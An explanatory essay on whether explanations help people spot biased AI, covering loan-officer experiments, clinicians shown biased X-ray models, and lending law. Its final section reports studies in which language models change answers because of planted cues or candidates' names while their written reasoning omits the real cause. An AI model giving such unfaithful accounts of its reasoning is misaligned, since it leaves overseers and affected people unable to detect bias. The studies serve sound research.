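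## Loan officers who chose not to see the explanation

In *Preference for Explainable AI*, a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, Chan (2026) let people acting as loan officers decide whether to see an explanation. Participants in Goyal and colleagues' loan experiment did not have that choice. Most of Chan's participants wanted the AI's prediction, but fewer than half wanted the reasons for it. People whose pay depended on loans being repaid were especially likely to choose not to see the reasons.

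### Two borrowers and a choice of what to see

Rand (2026) reports in *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* that Chan recruited 2,512 people online to review pairs of unemployed people who had asked a private US lender for $10,000 to cover living expenses. The loans were real, and the lender followed any response that Chan drew at random. In each pair, an AI estimated one borrower's chance of default at less than 10% and the other's at more than 90%. Participants could follow the AI and approve only the low-risk borrower, or override it and approve both.

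Some participants earned a fixed bonus of $0.50, while others earned $1.00 if the loan was repaid, according to *Preference for explainable AI*, Altiorem's summary of the paper. The second group had a financial reason to follow the AI.

Chan (2025) preregistered the other treatments in *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment*. Some participants always saw an explanation, some never did, and some could choose. Those who could choose got a hint that the AI might use financial factors, a hint that it might use demographic ones, or no hint. The explanation was a vague description of how a neural network predicts risk, the same description with SHAP results for the borrower's finances, or the description with SHAP results for finances, race and gender. For a comparison group, Chan replaced the borrowers' race and gender with whether their phone numbers were odd or even. He also planned to let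 about a quarter of participants choose whether to see the prediction.

### Predictions wanted, reasons declined

Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* reports that about 80% of participants chose to see the predictions, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation. Participants whose pay depended on loan repayment were more likely than the others to ask for predictions. They were also 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid explanations, according to Altiorem. The Harvard institute puts this gap at about 10 points in a condition that drew attention to checking the AI for fairness.

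The gap almost disappeared when phone numbers replaced race and gender. Chan also reports that it shrank when he framed the explanations as purely financial.

When explanations showed that race and gender had raised a borrower's predicted risk, participants were 7.4 percentage points (40.6%) more likely to treat the two borrowers equally. These figures imply a rise from about 18% to about 26%, so roughly three in four people still treated them unequally. The result held when Chan accounted for how accurate participants expected the AI to be. Participants who overrode the AI therefore seem to have objected to penalizing borrowers for race and gender, whether or not they thought the prediction was wrong.

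The explanation in this experiment listed race and gender. US law bars lenders from considering either, so a real chart would probably show a proxy instead, such as the college in Goyal and colleagues' study. An officer who doesn't recognise the proxy has no uncomfortable information to avoid, but won't learn about the bias by looking at the chart.

### Wilful ignorance, effort or indifference

Chan describes the avoidance as consistent with wilful ignorance. On this reading, people avoid the explanation because they suspect it will reveal discrimination and know they would then feel obliged to give up money.

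Some participants probably skipped the explanation just to save effort, since more than half declined it and the bonus accounts for only about 9 percentage points of that. But reading about phone numbers takes about as much effort as reading about race and gender. If participants paid for repayment had only been saving effort, they should have skipped both kinds of explanation more often than the others did.

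Indifference is harder to rule out. A participant who cares only about the $1.00 and will follow the AI whatever the explanation shows has no reason to read it, even if she isn't protecting her conscience. A participant with a fixed bonus loses nothing by approving both borrowers, so learning about a racial penalty could affect his decision. He would be more interested in an explanation involving race than in one involving phone numbers, while her interest would stay the same. Indifference would then produce a gap between the two pay groups only when race and gender were involved, which is the pattern Chan found.

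If they had to see the explanation, indifferent people would make the same decision, but some wilfully ignorant people would change theirs. Chan assigned some participants to always see an explanation and others never to see one, so the two conditions can be compared among people paid for repayment. The 7.4-point effect is evidence against indifference to the extent that people paid for repayment were among those who changed their decisions. The hints allow another test. If people paid for repayment are wilfully ignorant, a hint about demographics should make them less willing to look than a hint about finances does. If they are indifferent, it should only make the other group more willing.

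Chan also let participants reduce another person's bonus, at a cost to themselves of one cent per dollar. Altiorem reports that they took 13.3% of earnings from people whose pay depended on loan repayment and who had accepted a biased recommendation. The penalties were 51% higher for people who had chosen not to learn whether race and gender mattered. Participants evidently did not excuse people for avoiding this information. This makes it plausible that people avoid explanations for moral reasons, but it doesn't show why any particular person did so.

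The participants were not professional lenders and had at most a dollar at stake. A professional might have more money to lose by overriding the AI, but might also have a supervisor who expects to see the file. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment in which actual loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to evaluate the AI's recommendations critically. This suggests that instructions can affect how professionals use an AI. However, the experiment did not test whether they would choose to see an explanation that might reveal discrimination.

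### An explanation that becomes more useful

Chan's second experiment removed the conflict between fairness and money. Participants predicted whether a past borrower had repaid a loan that an AI had labelled high risk. The AI might have based that label on a two-year gap in the borrower's employment, and an explanation would show whether it had.

Participants stated the most they would pay for the explanation. In Chan's procedure, a random draw then set the price, and participants bought the explanation at that price if it was no higher than the amount they had stated. Their best strategy was to state their true value, because understating it risked missing a purchase they wanted and overstating it risked paying too much.

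They then learned, for free, that the borrower had spent the gap studying full-time for a professional certificate. Most people would otherwise assume the borrower had been dismissed. The new fact gives people a reason to distrust the label only if the gap caused it, so an explanation that shows what caused the label becomes more valuable.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose a correct prediction earns $1.00, and the AI's label is equally likely to come from the gap or from heavy debts. If it comes from debts, the borrower has a 20% chance of repaying. If it comes from the gap, the chance depends on what the borrower was doing during that time, which the AI has no data on. One in five of these borrowers was studying and has an 80% chance of repaying. The rest had lost their jobs and have a 20% chance. A participant who knows only that the label came from the gap should therefore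 estimate a 32% chance of repayment (0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 20%).

| What the participant knows about the gap | Chance of repayment if the gap caused the label | Chance of repayment if debts did | Best accuracy without explanation | Best accuracy with explanation | Value of explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32% | 20% | 74% | 74% | $0.00 |
| The borrower was studying | 80% | 20% | 50% | 80% | $0.30 |

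In the first row, "default" is the better guess whatever caused the label, so the explanation can't improve the participant's guess. In the second row, the better guess depends on the cause. Without the explanation, she can expect to be right at most 50% of the time. With it, she guesses "repaid" if the gap caused the label and "default" if debts did, and is right 80% of the time. She should now be willing to pay up to 30 cents for the explanation, which was previously worthless to her.

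Chan's participants instead offered 25.6% less for the explanation after learning about the certificate. Perhaps they felt that they now knew enough about the gap. Their offers rose by 23.7% only when Chan guided them through the reasoning. If they had offered less because they were tired of the task, the guidance should not have raised their offers. However, the guidance was a tutorial on why an explanation is useful, so participants may have offered more partly because they thought the researcher expected it.

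People might also choose not to look at an explanation even when no money or moral discomfort is involved. An officer who knows the applicant personally may think she doesn't need the explanation, even though her knowledge is what makes it useful. People who do see an explanation may still not combine it with what they know. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) reports an experiment in which people assessed candidates before and after seeing an AI's recommendation. Showing the AI's reasoning raised their trust in the AI but led them to make less use of relevant knowledge that only they had.

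### What European lenders must tell a customer

A legal duty to explain could limit this freedom to avoid explanations, depending on who receives them. In C-203/22, the Austrian case over the ten-euro phone contract, the duty is owed to the customer. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the credit agency whose assessment led to the refusal, did not give her meaningful information about how it had reached that assessment. Her credit score was good, according to the blog post *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), so she had reason to ask how the agency had used her data.

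The EU's Court of Justice held that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Merely handing over an algorithm is not enough, according to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (CJEU, 2025). If the company claims that the information contains trade secrets, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. National law cannot impose a blanket ban on access to trade secrets.

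Under this ruling, a lender that automates its decisions must be able to give a customer an explanation if she asks for one. She also has a motive to read it that Chan's participants lacked. But the ruling does not require a loan officer to read anything before deciding, and the customer receives an explanation only of her own case.

### US rules after the withdrawals

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require lenders to give refused applicants specific reasons. In its 2022 circular on complex algorithms, *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said that a lender could not use an opaque model as an excuse for failing to do so. It also warned that post hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to check their accuracy. A 2023 circular covered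 the proper use of the Bureau's sample refusal forms.

The Bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025 in a notice published in the Federal Register (2025), and Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining* still listed them as withdrawn on 2 April 2026. The notice covered 67 documents, according to the National Consumer Law Center's summary, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). In the notice, the Bureau said that its guidance had in many instances interpreted the law in ways inconsistent with the statutes, that it wanted to issue less guidance and reduce the burden on companies, and that it was cutting back enforcement. Its reasons did not single out either circular.

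The duty to give reasons remains because it comes from the Act and Regulation B, not from the circulars. A lender must still state the principal reasons for a refusal, and those reasons must accurately describe factors it considered. It can't just write that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. Lenders no longer have the Bureau's explicit statement of how these rules apply to complex models, and they may have less reason to fear enforcement.

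### Could a borrower find a proxy in the list?

A list of reasons can reveal a proxy if one feature has a large effect and the borrower recognises it as a proxy. In the opening example, the postcode was the only feature that counted against the refused applicant. An accurate list would name it, and he might know that postcodes in his city correlate with ethnicity.

Suppose a lender deducts 8 points from a woman's score for low income, 7 for debt, 5 for a short time in her job and 4 for a missed payment. It also deducts 2 points for each of the three proxies for gender from the earlier example: a first name, a magazine subscription and purchases at a clothing shop. She misses the pass mark by 5 points. If the lender lists only the four largest deductions, every reason it gives is true, but she has no way to tell that she would have passed without the 6 points deducted for proxies for her gender.

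An applicant may not recognise a proxy even when it is on the list. Under Regulation B's official commentary, a lender must disclose a decisive factor such as "age of automobile" even if its connection to creditworthiness is unclear to the applicant. The lender does not have to explain how or why the factor counted against her. She would need data on other applicants to find out whether the age of a car is a proxy for ethnicity. The European approach, which may include telling her what change would have altered the result, has the same limitation.

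A list is more useful for correcting mistakes, such as a missed payment that belongs to someone else. The 2022 circular also cites court rulings that having to explain refusals discourages lenders from discriminating. That argument is strongest when a lender would have to write down a reason it knows is indefensible, and weaker when neither the lender nor the borrower has noticed that a variable is a proxy.

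Detecting such a proxy usually requires comparing groups of applicants, and US rules now give lenders less reason to do so. In April 2026, the Bureau removed the "effects test" from Regulation B. Under that test, a neutral practice could count as discrimination because of its unequal results. Mondaq's *Advocacy Groups And Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule* (2026) quotes the new commentary, which covers neutral criteria only if a lender designs or applies them as proxies, intending to favour or harm a protected group. Under the Bureau's reading of the Act, the unequal acceptance rates in Goyal and colleagues' loan model would no longer be enough by themselves for a claim.

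The revised rule took effect on 21 July 2026. Fair-housing and credit organisations and two companies that test lending models for bias have challenged it in court, but they did not ask the judge to suspend it while the case proceeds. Written arguments will continue until January 2027, according to Mondaq's *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB's Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward* (2026). Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development association filed a second lawsuit on 29 October.

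Lenders may still look for proxies and monitor outcomes by group for their own purposes, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*. But a lender that finds a proxy and keeps using it may find it harder to deny intent to discriminate than one that never checked. This could give lenders a legal motive to avoid the information, similar to the financial motive Chan gave his participants.

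## Clinicians shown heatmaps from a biased diagnostic model

Unlike Chan's online participants, a doctor looking at a heatmap on a chest X-ray can check it against her knowledge of the disease. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, JAMA, 2023) tested whether this knowledge helps clinicians avoid being misled by a deliberately biased model.

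The US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. That policy protects patients only if clinicians can recognise bad reasoning.

### Three planted biases

The patients in the study had acute respiratory failure, which usually comes from pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). Some patients have more than one. Each cause needs a different drug, so a wrong diagnosis can lead to the wrong treatment.

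The researchers recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each clinician worked through nine cases online. For each case, they reviewed the patient's symptoms, examination and laboratory results, and chest X-ray, then judged how likely each of the three causes was. According to MDedge, the first two cases were without AI, the next six included AI predictions, and the last included advice from a hypothetical colleague.

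Three of the six AI cases came with predictions from a sound model and three with predictions from a biased one. The Hospitalist reports that the researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heatmaps with the predictions and 231 to see predictions alone. Each clinician encountered one of three biases, which ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, a copy of the trial's registration, describes:

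| Diagnosis | When the biased model always gave a high likelihood |
|---|---|
| Pneumonia | The patient was 80 or older |
| Heart failure | The patient's body mass index was 30 or more |
| COPD | The researchers had applied a certain filter to the X-ray |

Predictions for the other two diagnoses came from the sound model.

For the age bias, the researchers trained a model to predict age from X-rays and presented its output as a prediction of pneumonia. Its heatmap highlighted the collarbones, chest bones and vertebrae, where low bone density is a sign of age. The sound model's heatmap for a patient with pneumonia highlighted part of the lung. Body weight doesn't show up in one particular area, since fat and soft tissue surround the whole chest, and a filter changes the entire image.

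### The effect on accuracy

Without AI, clinicians answered correctly about 73% of the time. The table adds each reported change to that baseline. The figure for the biased model with heatmaps comes from *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), which cites the study, and the other figures come from the University of Michigan.

| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy | Resulting accuracy |
|---|---|---|
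| Sound model, prediction only | +2.9 points | about 76% |
| Sound model, prediction and heatmap | +4.4 points | about 77% |
| Biased model, prediction only | −11.3 points | about 62% |
| Biased model, prediction and heatmap | −9.1 points | about 64% |

The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy far more than the sound model raised it. Fatigue can't explain the drop, because in the same part of the survey the same clinicians improved on cases where they saw the sound model's output.

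The researchers had predicted that heatmaps would partly restore accuracy. Healthcare Dive reports that the improvement with the biased model was 2.3 points and not statistically significant. This doesn't show that heatmaps had no effect. A rough calculation, which is not from the paper, shows how small a benefit the study could have detected. If only the answers about the biased diagnosis count, each clinician gave three, or nearly 700 per group. Treating these answers as independent, the 95% margin of error for the difference between the groups is

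$$1.96\sqrt{0.63 \times 0.37 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{678}+\tfrac{1}{693}\right)} \approx 0.051$$

or about 5 points either way. Counting all nine answers per clinician reduces the margin to about 3 points, but answers from the same person tend to be similar, which would widen it again. Either way, the data are compatible with no benefit and with a benefit of 5 points. To detect a true gain of 2.3 points reliably, the researchers would have needed between three and ten times as many clinicians.

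Even a gain of 5 points would have offset less than half of the loss. The 1.5-point advantage of heatmaps with the sound model is also too small to distinguish from chance on this calculation.

Many participants had no particular reason to look for bias. According to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, 66.7% were unaware that patient demographics can bias AI models. Only 31.6% had used a decision support tool before.

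### Why knowing anatomy was not enough

A heatmap shows which areas of an image influenced the model's prediction, but not what the model inferred from them. To detect the age bias from a highlighted collarbone, a clinician had to think of bone density, connect it with age, and suspect that the model was using age to predict pneumonia. Ribs also overlap the lungs in a chest X-ray, so a highlighted rib can look like highlighted lung tissue.

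A clinician who realized the model was using age might still have found this reasonable, because pneumonia is more common in old people. But the model gave every patient over 80 a high score, whatever the rest of the case suggested. That pattern is visible only across patients, and each clinician saw three biased predictions mixed with three sound ones. A doctor who knows that obesity increases the risk of heart failure could excuse the weight bias in the same way.

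The filter would have been even harder to identify. Like the sharpness that revealed the source of some COVID-19 X-rays, it had no specific location for a heatmap to highlight, and clinicians aren't trained to look for it.

Clinicians have a better chance of spotting a spurious or biased variable when the explanation names it. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care and treated a priest's visit as a strong sign that the patient would soon die. Clinicians can see that this model would go wrong if visiting habits changed, without having to interpret pixels. The asthma rule in the pneumonia model was similarly easy to question, because people could read both the variable and the direction of its effect.

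The accuracy figures don't show why clinicians made mistakes. Some may have ignored the heatmap and used the score, while others may have noticed that it highlighted bones but not understood what that meant. Others may have distrusted the model but been unable to reach the right diagnosis alone, since clinicians got about a quarter of the answers wrong even without AI.

### Would it be different in a hospital?

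Clinicians may be more careful with real patients than in an online survey, but they may also be busier, so we can't assume that the harm would be smaller. Giving clinicians deliberately misleading predictions about real patients would be hard to justify, but researchers can make a simulation more realistic. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, doctors examined a mannequin in a simulation suite while an experimenter played the nurse and asked them what to prescribe for sepsis. Some of the AI recommendations were unsafe.

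The study also tested only one kind of explanation, and the participants had little practice with it. Training might have taught them that a highlighted bone can mean the model is using the patient's age. But the trainers would have needed to know which shortcuts to cover, and a hospital that knew this could test the model for those shortcuts directly.

Repeated use is harder to dismiss. In Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, a review of 274 randomised trials found that only 51 dealt with the way people's behaviour changes as they use an algorithm. Wang and Baiocchi distinguish the immediate effect $\delta$, which an algorithm has the first time someone uses it, from the habituation effect $\Delta$, which is the additional change after earlier use. The full effect of deploying the algorithm is

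$$\tau = \delta + \Delta$$

A survey with six AI cases mostly measures $\delta$. Suppose wrong advice initially lowers clinicians' accuracy by 11 points. The full effect is −3 points if they learn over months to discount the advice and regain 8 points, but −15 if they become complacent and lose another 4. The JAMA study doesn't show which is more likely. To measure both effects, Wang and Baiocchi propose starting and stopping the algorithm at randomly chosen times that differ between clinicians.

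### Hiding the wrong predictions

If clinicians can't recognise bad predictions, software could try to withhold them. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this with 259 clinicians in nine states. The cases again concerned respiratory failure, but nobody saw heatmaps. Clinicians first handled three cases alone. In the next six, one group saw every prediction, while the other saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of predictions likely to do harm.

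The table shows treatment decisions for the conditions on which the software would withhold its prediction, with 95% confidence intervals:

| | Alone | Wrong predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 62% (47–75) | 50% (36–65) | 55% (40–69) |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% (18–67) | 55% (28–79) | 41% (19–68) |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% (22–42) | 41% (31–53) | 42% (31–53) |

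Wrong predictions lowered accuracy by 12 points (p < 0.001), close to the drop in the earlier study. When those predictions were withheld, unneeded treatment returned to its original level, but clinicians missed more of the treatments that patients needed. Some may have taken a withheld prediction to mean that the patient didn't have the condition, although everyone in this group had confirmed in a knowledge check that it did not mean this.

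The test also favored withholding, because the researchers used the correct diagnoses to hide every wrong prediction, along with a few correct ones. Real software would have to guess which predictions were wrong and would fail to hide some of them.

Expertise seemed to offer some protection against the model's errors. Wrong predictions lowered accuracy by 10 points among physicians and by 18 among nurse practitioners and physician assistants, whose training is shorter. Jabbour and colleagues did not test this difference for significance because the groups were too small.

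### Other explanations, other clinicians

Other explanation formats have not clearly solved the problem. *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) surveyed 33 physicians and medical students about X-ray diagnoses presented with eight kinds of explanation and with none. In each condition, participants judged one correct and one incorrect AI diagnosis. Across all conditions, half trusted the incorrect diagnoses. Heatmaps led to the most false diagnoses, and participants rated them less understandable than no explanation (2.7 against 3.2 on a five-point scale).

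Participants preferred a box around the abnormality together with a written report, which scored 4.2 for understandability. Even so, 32% of their diagnoses with this combination were false and another 20% were partly false. With so few participants and only two diagnoses for each format, differences between formats could reflect how hard the X-rays were to diagnose.

When the AI is mostly right, a heatmap may add little. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans alone, then with an AI prediction, then with both the prediction and a SmoothGrad heatmap. Accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the heatmap. The second increase was not significant and amounts to about 7 more correct readings out of 875. Another look at the scan might have produced the same gain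 without the heatmap.

Some studies have found a benefit, including two cited in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025). In a 2024 study by Prinster and colleagues, radiologists were more accurate and more receptive to the AI's recommendations with explanations of the individual X-ray than with explanations based on typical examples. Being more receptive helps only when the recommendations are right. In a 2023 study by Gaube and colleagues, explanations helped less experienced clinicians but gave experts no significant benefit.

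Explanations may also harm inexperienced users more. In dermatology experiments by Xu and colleagues, summarised in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), explanations made lay people more inclined to follow the AI uncritically, while experienced physicians better resisted wrong advice. The two findings are compatible if explanations make advice more persuasive to people with little knowledge of their own, who then do better when the AI is right and worse when it is wrong.

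*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports the effect of written explanations separately for correct and wrong advice. People followed correct advice 74.6% of the time with an explanation and 69.9% without one (p = 0.007). They overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with an explanation and 40.0% without one, a difference that could easily be chance. The effect on how often people followed advice did not differ significantly between correct and wrong advice (p = 0.387), and the paper warns against reading the results as evidence that people could tell the two apart.

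### Errors that outlast the AI

If a hospital switches off a model after discovering it is biased, the staff may continue to make the model's mistakes. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, studied this with a simulated diagnosis that anyone can learn in a few minutes. Participants saw pictures of tissue with dark and light cells and had to say whether a fictitious disease was present. For half of the participants, mostly dark cells meant disease, and for the other half, mostly light cells did.

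A fictitious AI labelled most of the samples correctly but always mislabelled those with 40% dark and 60% light cells. People working alone rarely got these samples wrong. The table shows how often participants misclassified them in two online experiments, with about 100 people in each group:

| Order of work | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2: with AI, then alone | 35% | 18% |
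| Experiment 2: alone throughout | 6% | 5% |
| Experiment 3: with AI, then alone | 37% | 33% |
| Experiment 3: alone, then with AI | 7% | 37% |

People who had worked with the AI kept making its mistake when they later worked without it. They also tended to extend the mistake to samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which the AI had never labelled. In Experiment 3, 80.7% of participants said they had noticed errors in the AI's advice, so noticing errors was not enough to stop people from adopting them.

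Practising alone first did not help Vicente and Matute's participants either. They practised on different samples from the ones they later judged, whereas the people in the apartment experiments who made their own estimates first had already formed an opinion of the same apartments.

Vicente and Matute write that AI can influence people in the long term, but the second phase of their study followed directly after the first. Some participants may only have needed time to start looking closely at the samples again. The rental-market study by Wang, Liang and Yin found no significant lasting effect, so an AI's bias doesn't always persist. Evidence from real clinicians is thin, though Vicente and Matute's later paper cites a case study by Kwong and colleagues in which clinicians unintentionally changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing a model's predictions.

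### What a warning can do

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, used the same task to test whether a warning protects people. In the first experiment, they told some of 175 students that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong and others that 80% were correct, which is the same information. A third group learned nothing about its accuracy. On the samples the AI mislabelled, the students made these errors:

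| What students learned | With AI | After the AI was gone |
|---|---|---|
| "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| Nothing | 29% | 19% |

The averages favour the warning, but only some of the differences were statistically significant. The "20% wrong" group made significantly fewer errors than the uninformed group only in the second half of the AI phase, and the groups no longer differed significantly once the AI was removed. The two wordings of the warning never differed significantly from each other. The warning also did not significantly reduce participants' tendency to extend the AI's mistake to the evenly mixed samples.

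In a second experiment, a general warning that AI can be wrong or biased reduced the errors people carried over. The third experiment added a group that worked without AI throughout, and people who received both the warning and the AI's help still made more errors than this group.

In the first experiment, students made almost no errors on the samples the AI labelled correctly, so the warning did not make them reject good advice. But in the dog-breed study by Adebayo and colleagues, a warning lowered people's ratings of the sound model as well as the faulty one. Once the students were suspicious, they could look at the cells and see the right answer. Clinicians often lack this advantage, since a clinician told to distrust a pneumonia score still has to work out whether the patient has pneumonia.

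## Language models that explain themselves in words

A clinician who sees a highlighted collarbone has to work out what the model inferred from it. A language model can write out reasons for its answer, for example that an applicant's debts are high for her income. This leaves the reader much less to interpret, but the written reasons may omit the factor that decided the answer.

An attribution can mislead, as it did with suppressor variables, but a fixed rule derives it from what the model computes. A language model writes an explanation the way it writes any other text, by repeatedly choosing a likely next word. No step in this process compares the explanation with the computation that produced the answer.

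Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes the process as

$$c \sim M(\cdot \mid x), \qquad \hat{y} \sim M(\cdot \mid x, c)$$

The model generates its reasoning from the input, then generates the answer from the input and the reasoning together. The reasoning can therefore affect the answer, unlike an explanation written afterwards. But the answer also depends directly on the input. If the input is a job application, the applicant's name can influence both the decision and the choice of reasons without appearing in those reasons.

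### Planting a cue

Researchers usually test written reasoning by planting a cue that should not decide the answer:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a cue that points to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option C.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switched to the answer the cue suggested.
4. Count how often the reasoning in these cases mentions the cue.

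According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023. Their cues included answers attributed to an authority and patterns in the position of the correct answer. These systematically shifted the models' answers on a set of difficult reasoning tasks, but the models did not mention them in their written reasoning.

Reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought, mention cues more often. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) put a black square beside the correct choice in several easy example questions, then beside a possibly wrong choice in the real one. When the square changed the answer, the best older model mentioned it 3% of the time. Reasoning models from Qwen, DeepSeek and Google mentioned it 17%, 25% and 35% of the time. Young also cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues,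 in which, across six kinds of cue, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the cue 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

Young tried the same six kinds of cue on 12 reasoning models with publicly available weights. The rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, depending on the model. They also depended on the cue:

| Cue | Answers changed | Reasoning mentioned the cue |
|---|---|---|
| The answer the model supposedly gave before | 650 | 35.5% |
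| A professor's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The answer an automatic grader expects | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| An answer key obtained without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The sixth cue changed the order of the choices, which left no added text for the reasoning to mention.

These percentages depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study, almost twice its rate in the earlier one, probably in part because Young's cues were more explicit. When Young used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the reasoning acknowledged the cue, the rate for the professor's opinion was 53.9%. A second procedure, which combined keyword searches with three other language models, gave a rate of 97.3% for the same cue.

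Acknowledgements are rarer in the final answer, which is often all that users see. In a rough keyword count, Young found them in about 87.5% of reasoning texts but only 28.6% of final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement, but they were told only to select an answer, so a short reply without reasons is unsurprising.

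### Mentioning a cue and using it

A model's mention of a cue does not prove that the cue affected its answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* points out that the model may bring up the cue only in a final check, after reaching its answer by other means.

Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, therefore looked for places where a model stated that it had decided to tailor its answer to a cue about the user's views. They asked 15 models about contested questions, such as a county vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and put the cue either in the user's message or in the output of a software tool, such as an email search. The cue either stated the user's preference outright or left the model to infer it.

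With all 15 models, the reasoning recorded a decision to follow the preference less often when the information came from a tool, and less often when the model had to infer it. Gema and colleagues calculate the share of answers that match the preference without any such record as

$$\text{UAR} = \text{CFR} \times (1 - \text{VCR})$$

CFR is the share of answers that match the preference, and VCR is the share of those matching answers whose reasoning records the decision. If half the answers match and 60% of those have a record, then 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%, of all answers match without a record.

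Some of the matches may be coincidences. Gema and colleagues gave each scenario cues for both sides, so a model that ignored the cue and always took the same side would match it half the time. In their data, 43% to 58% of answers matched the cue. They kept only cases in which the model had taken no firm position without a cue, but this does not rule out coincidence. If models overlook information from tools more often, a larger share of those matches would be accidental, and the model would have made no decision to follow the cue that its reasoning could mention.

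They also tested how much the reasoning helps a reader detect tailoring. Another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, acted as the reader and scored how far each answer had been tailored to the user. With the reasoning, its AUC was 0.71 to 0.73. The reasoning added only 0.01 to 0.02 over the question and answer alone when the preference was in the user's message, and no detectable amount when the preference came from a tool. A weaker reader, GPT-4o-mini, gained slightly more, 0.02 to 0.03.

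### The same résumé under another name

A hiring test comes closer to the biases that auditors look for. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked language models to screen real résumés for information technology jobs. They changed only the names and pronouns to suggest the candidate's race (Black or white) and gender (woman or man).

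The models treated the candidates almost equally when given simple instructions that warned against discrimination. The gap in interview rates grew to as much as 12 percentage points when Karvonen and Marks added realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Any bias that appeared favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

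Keyword searches and a review by GPT-4o found no mention of race or gender in the written justifications. In one setting, Claude Sonnet 4 favoured Black and female candidates by 10 to 11 points. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which its decision changed with the name and pronouns, and found that its reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

One of these résumés described an engineer with about 20 years of experience, mostly in the military. When the name was Tamika Williams, the model wrote that the core skills were transferable and recommended an interview. When the name was Todd Baker, the model rejected the candidate, citing the mainly military experience and an outdated résumé format. Both responses listed the military background and the format as concerns. A recruiter who read only one response would find a plausible reason for the decision, much as people found one for the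 apartment's price in its bathrooms.

One changed decision is weak evidence of bias, because any small edit to a résumé may change a close decision. A difference in interview rates across many résumés is much stronger evidence.

A candidate's college could have the same effect as their name. Karvonen and Marks removed the names and added a line saying which college's alumni network each candidate belonged to. Several models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black colleges, over those from Georgetown and Emory. Colleges also differ in other ways, such as prestige, but the bias shrank when the researchers neutralised the models' internal signals for race.

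They acknowledge that their set-up left out much of a real hiring process, including detailed job descriptions. Whether the reasons mention race or gender also depends partly on which model is used. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 67.5% of Grok 4.1 Fast's ordinary responses mentioned one race-related feature, compared with 6% of GPT-4.1's. In loan decisions, Grok's responses sometimes described such details as irrelevant.

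### Readers who have to catch the mistake

People can still learn something about a model from its written explanations. In the human study in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), explanations helped participants predict how a model would answer altered questions and also made them more confident. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports a similar gain in prediction for every model it evaluated, with another model making the predictions instead of people.

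An explanation can help people predict a model's decisions without revealing a bias. Suppose a candidate's name changes 4 decisions in 100 and skills determine the rest. An explanation that accurately described the role of skills would help a reader predict most decisions, but it wouldn't show that the name changed the other four.

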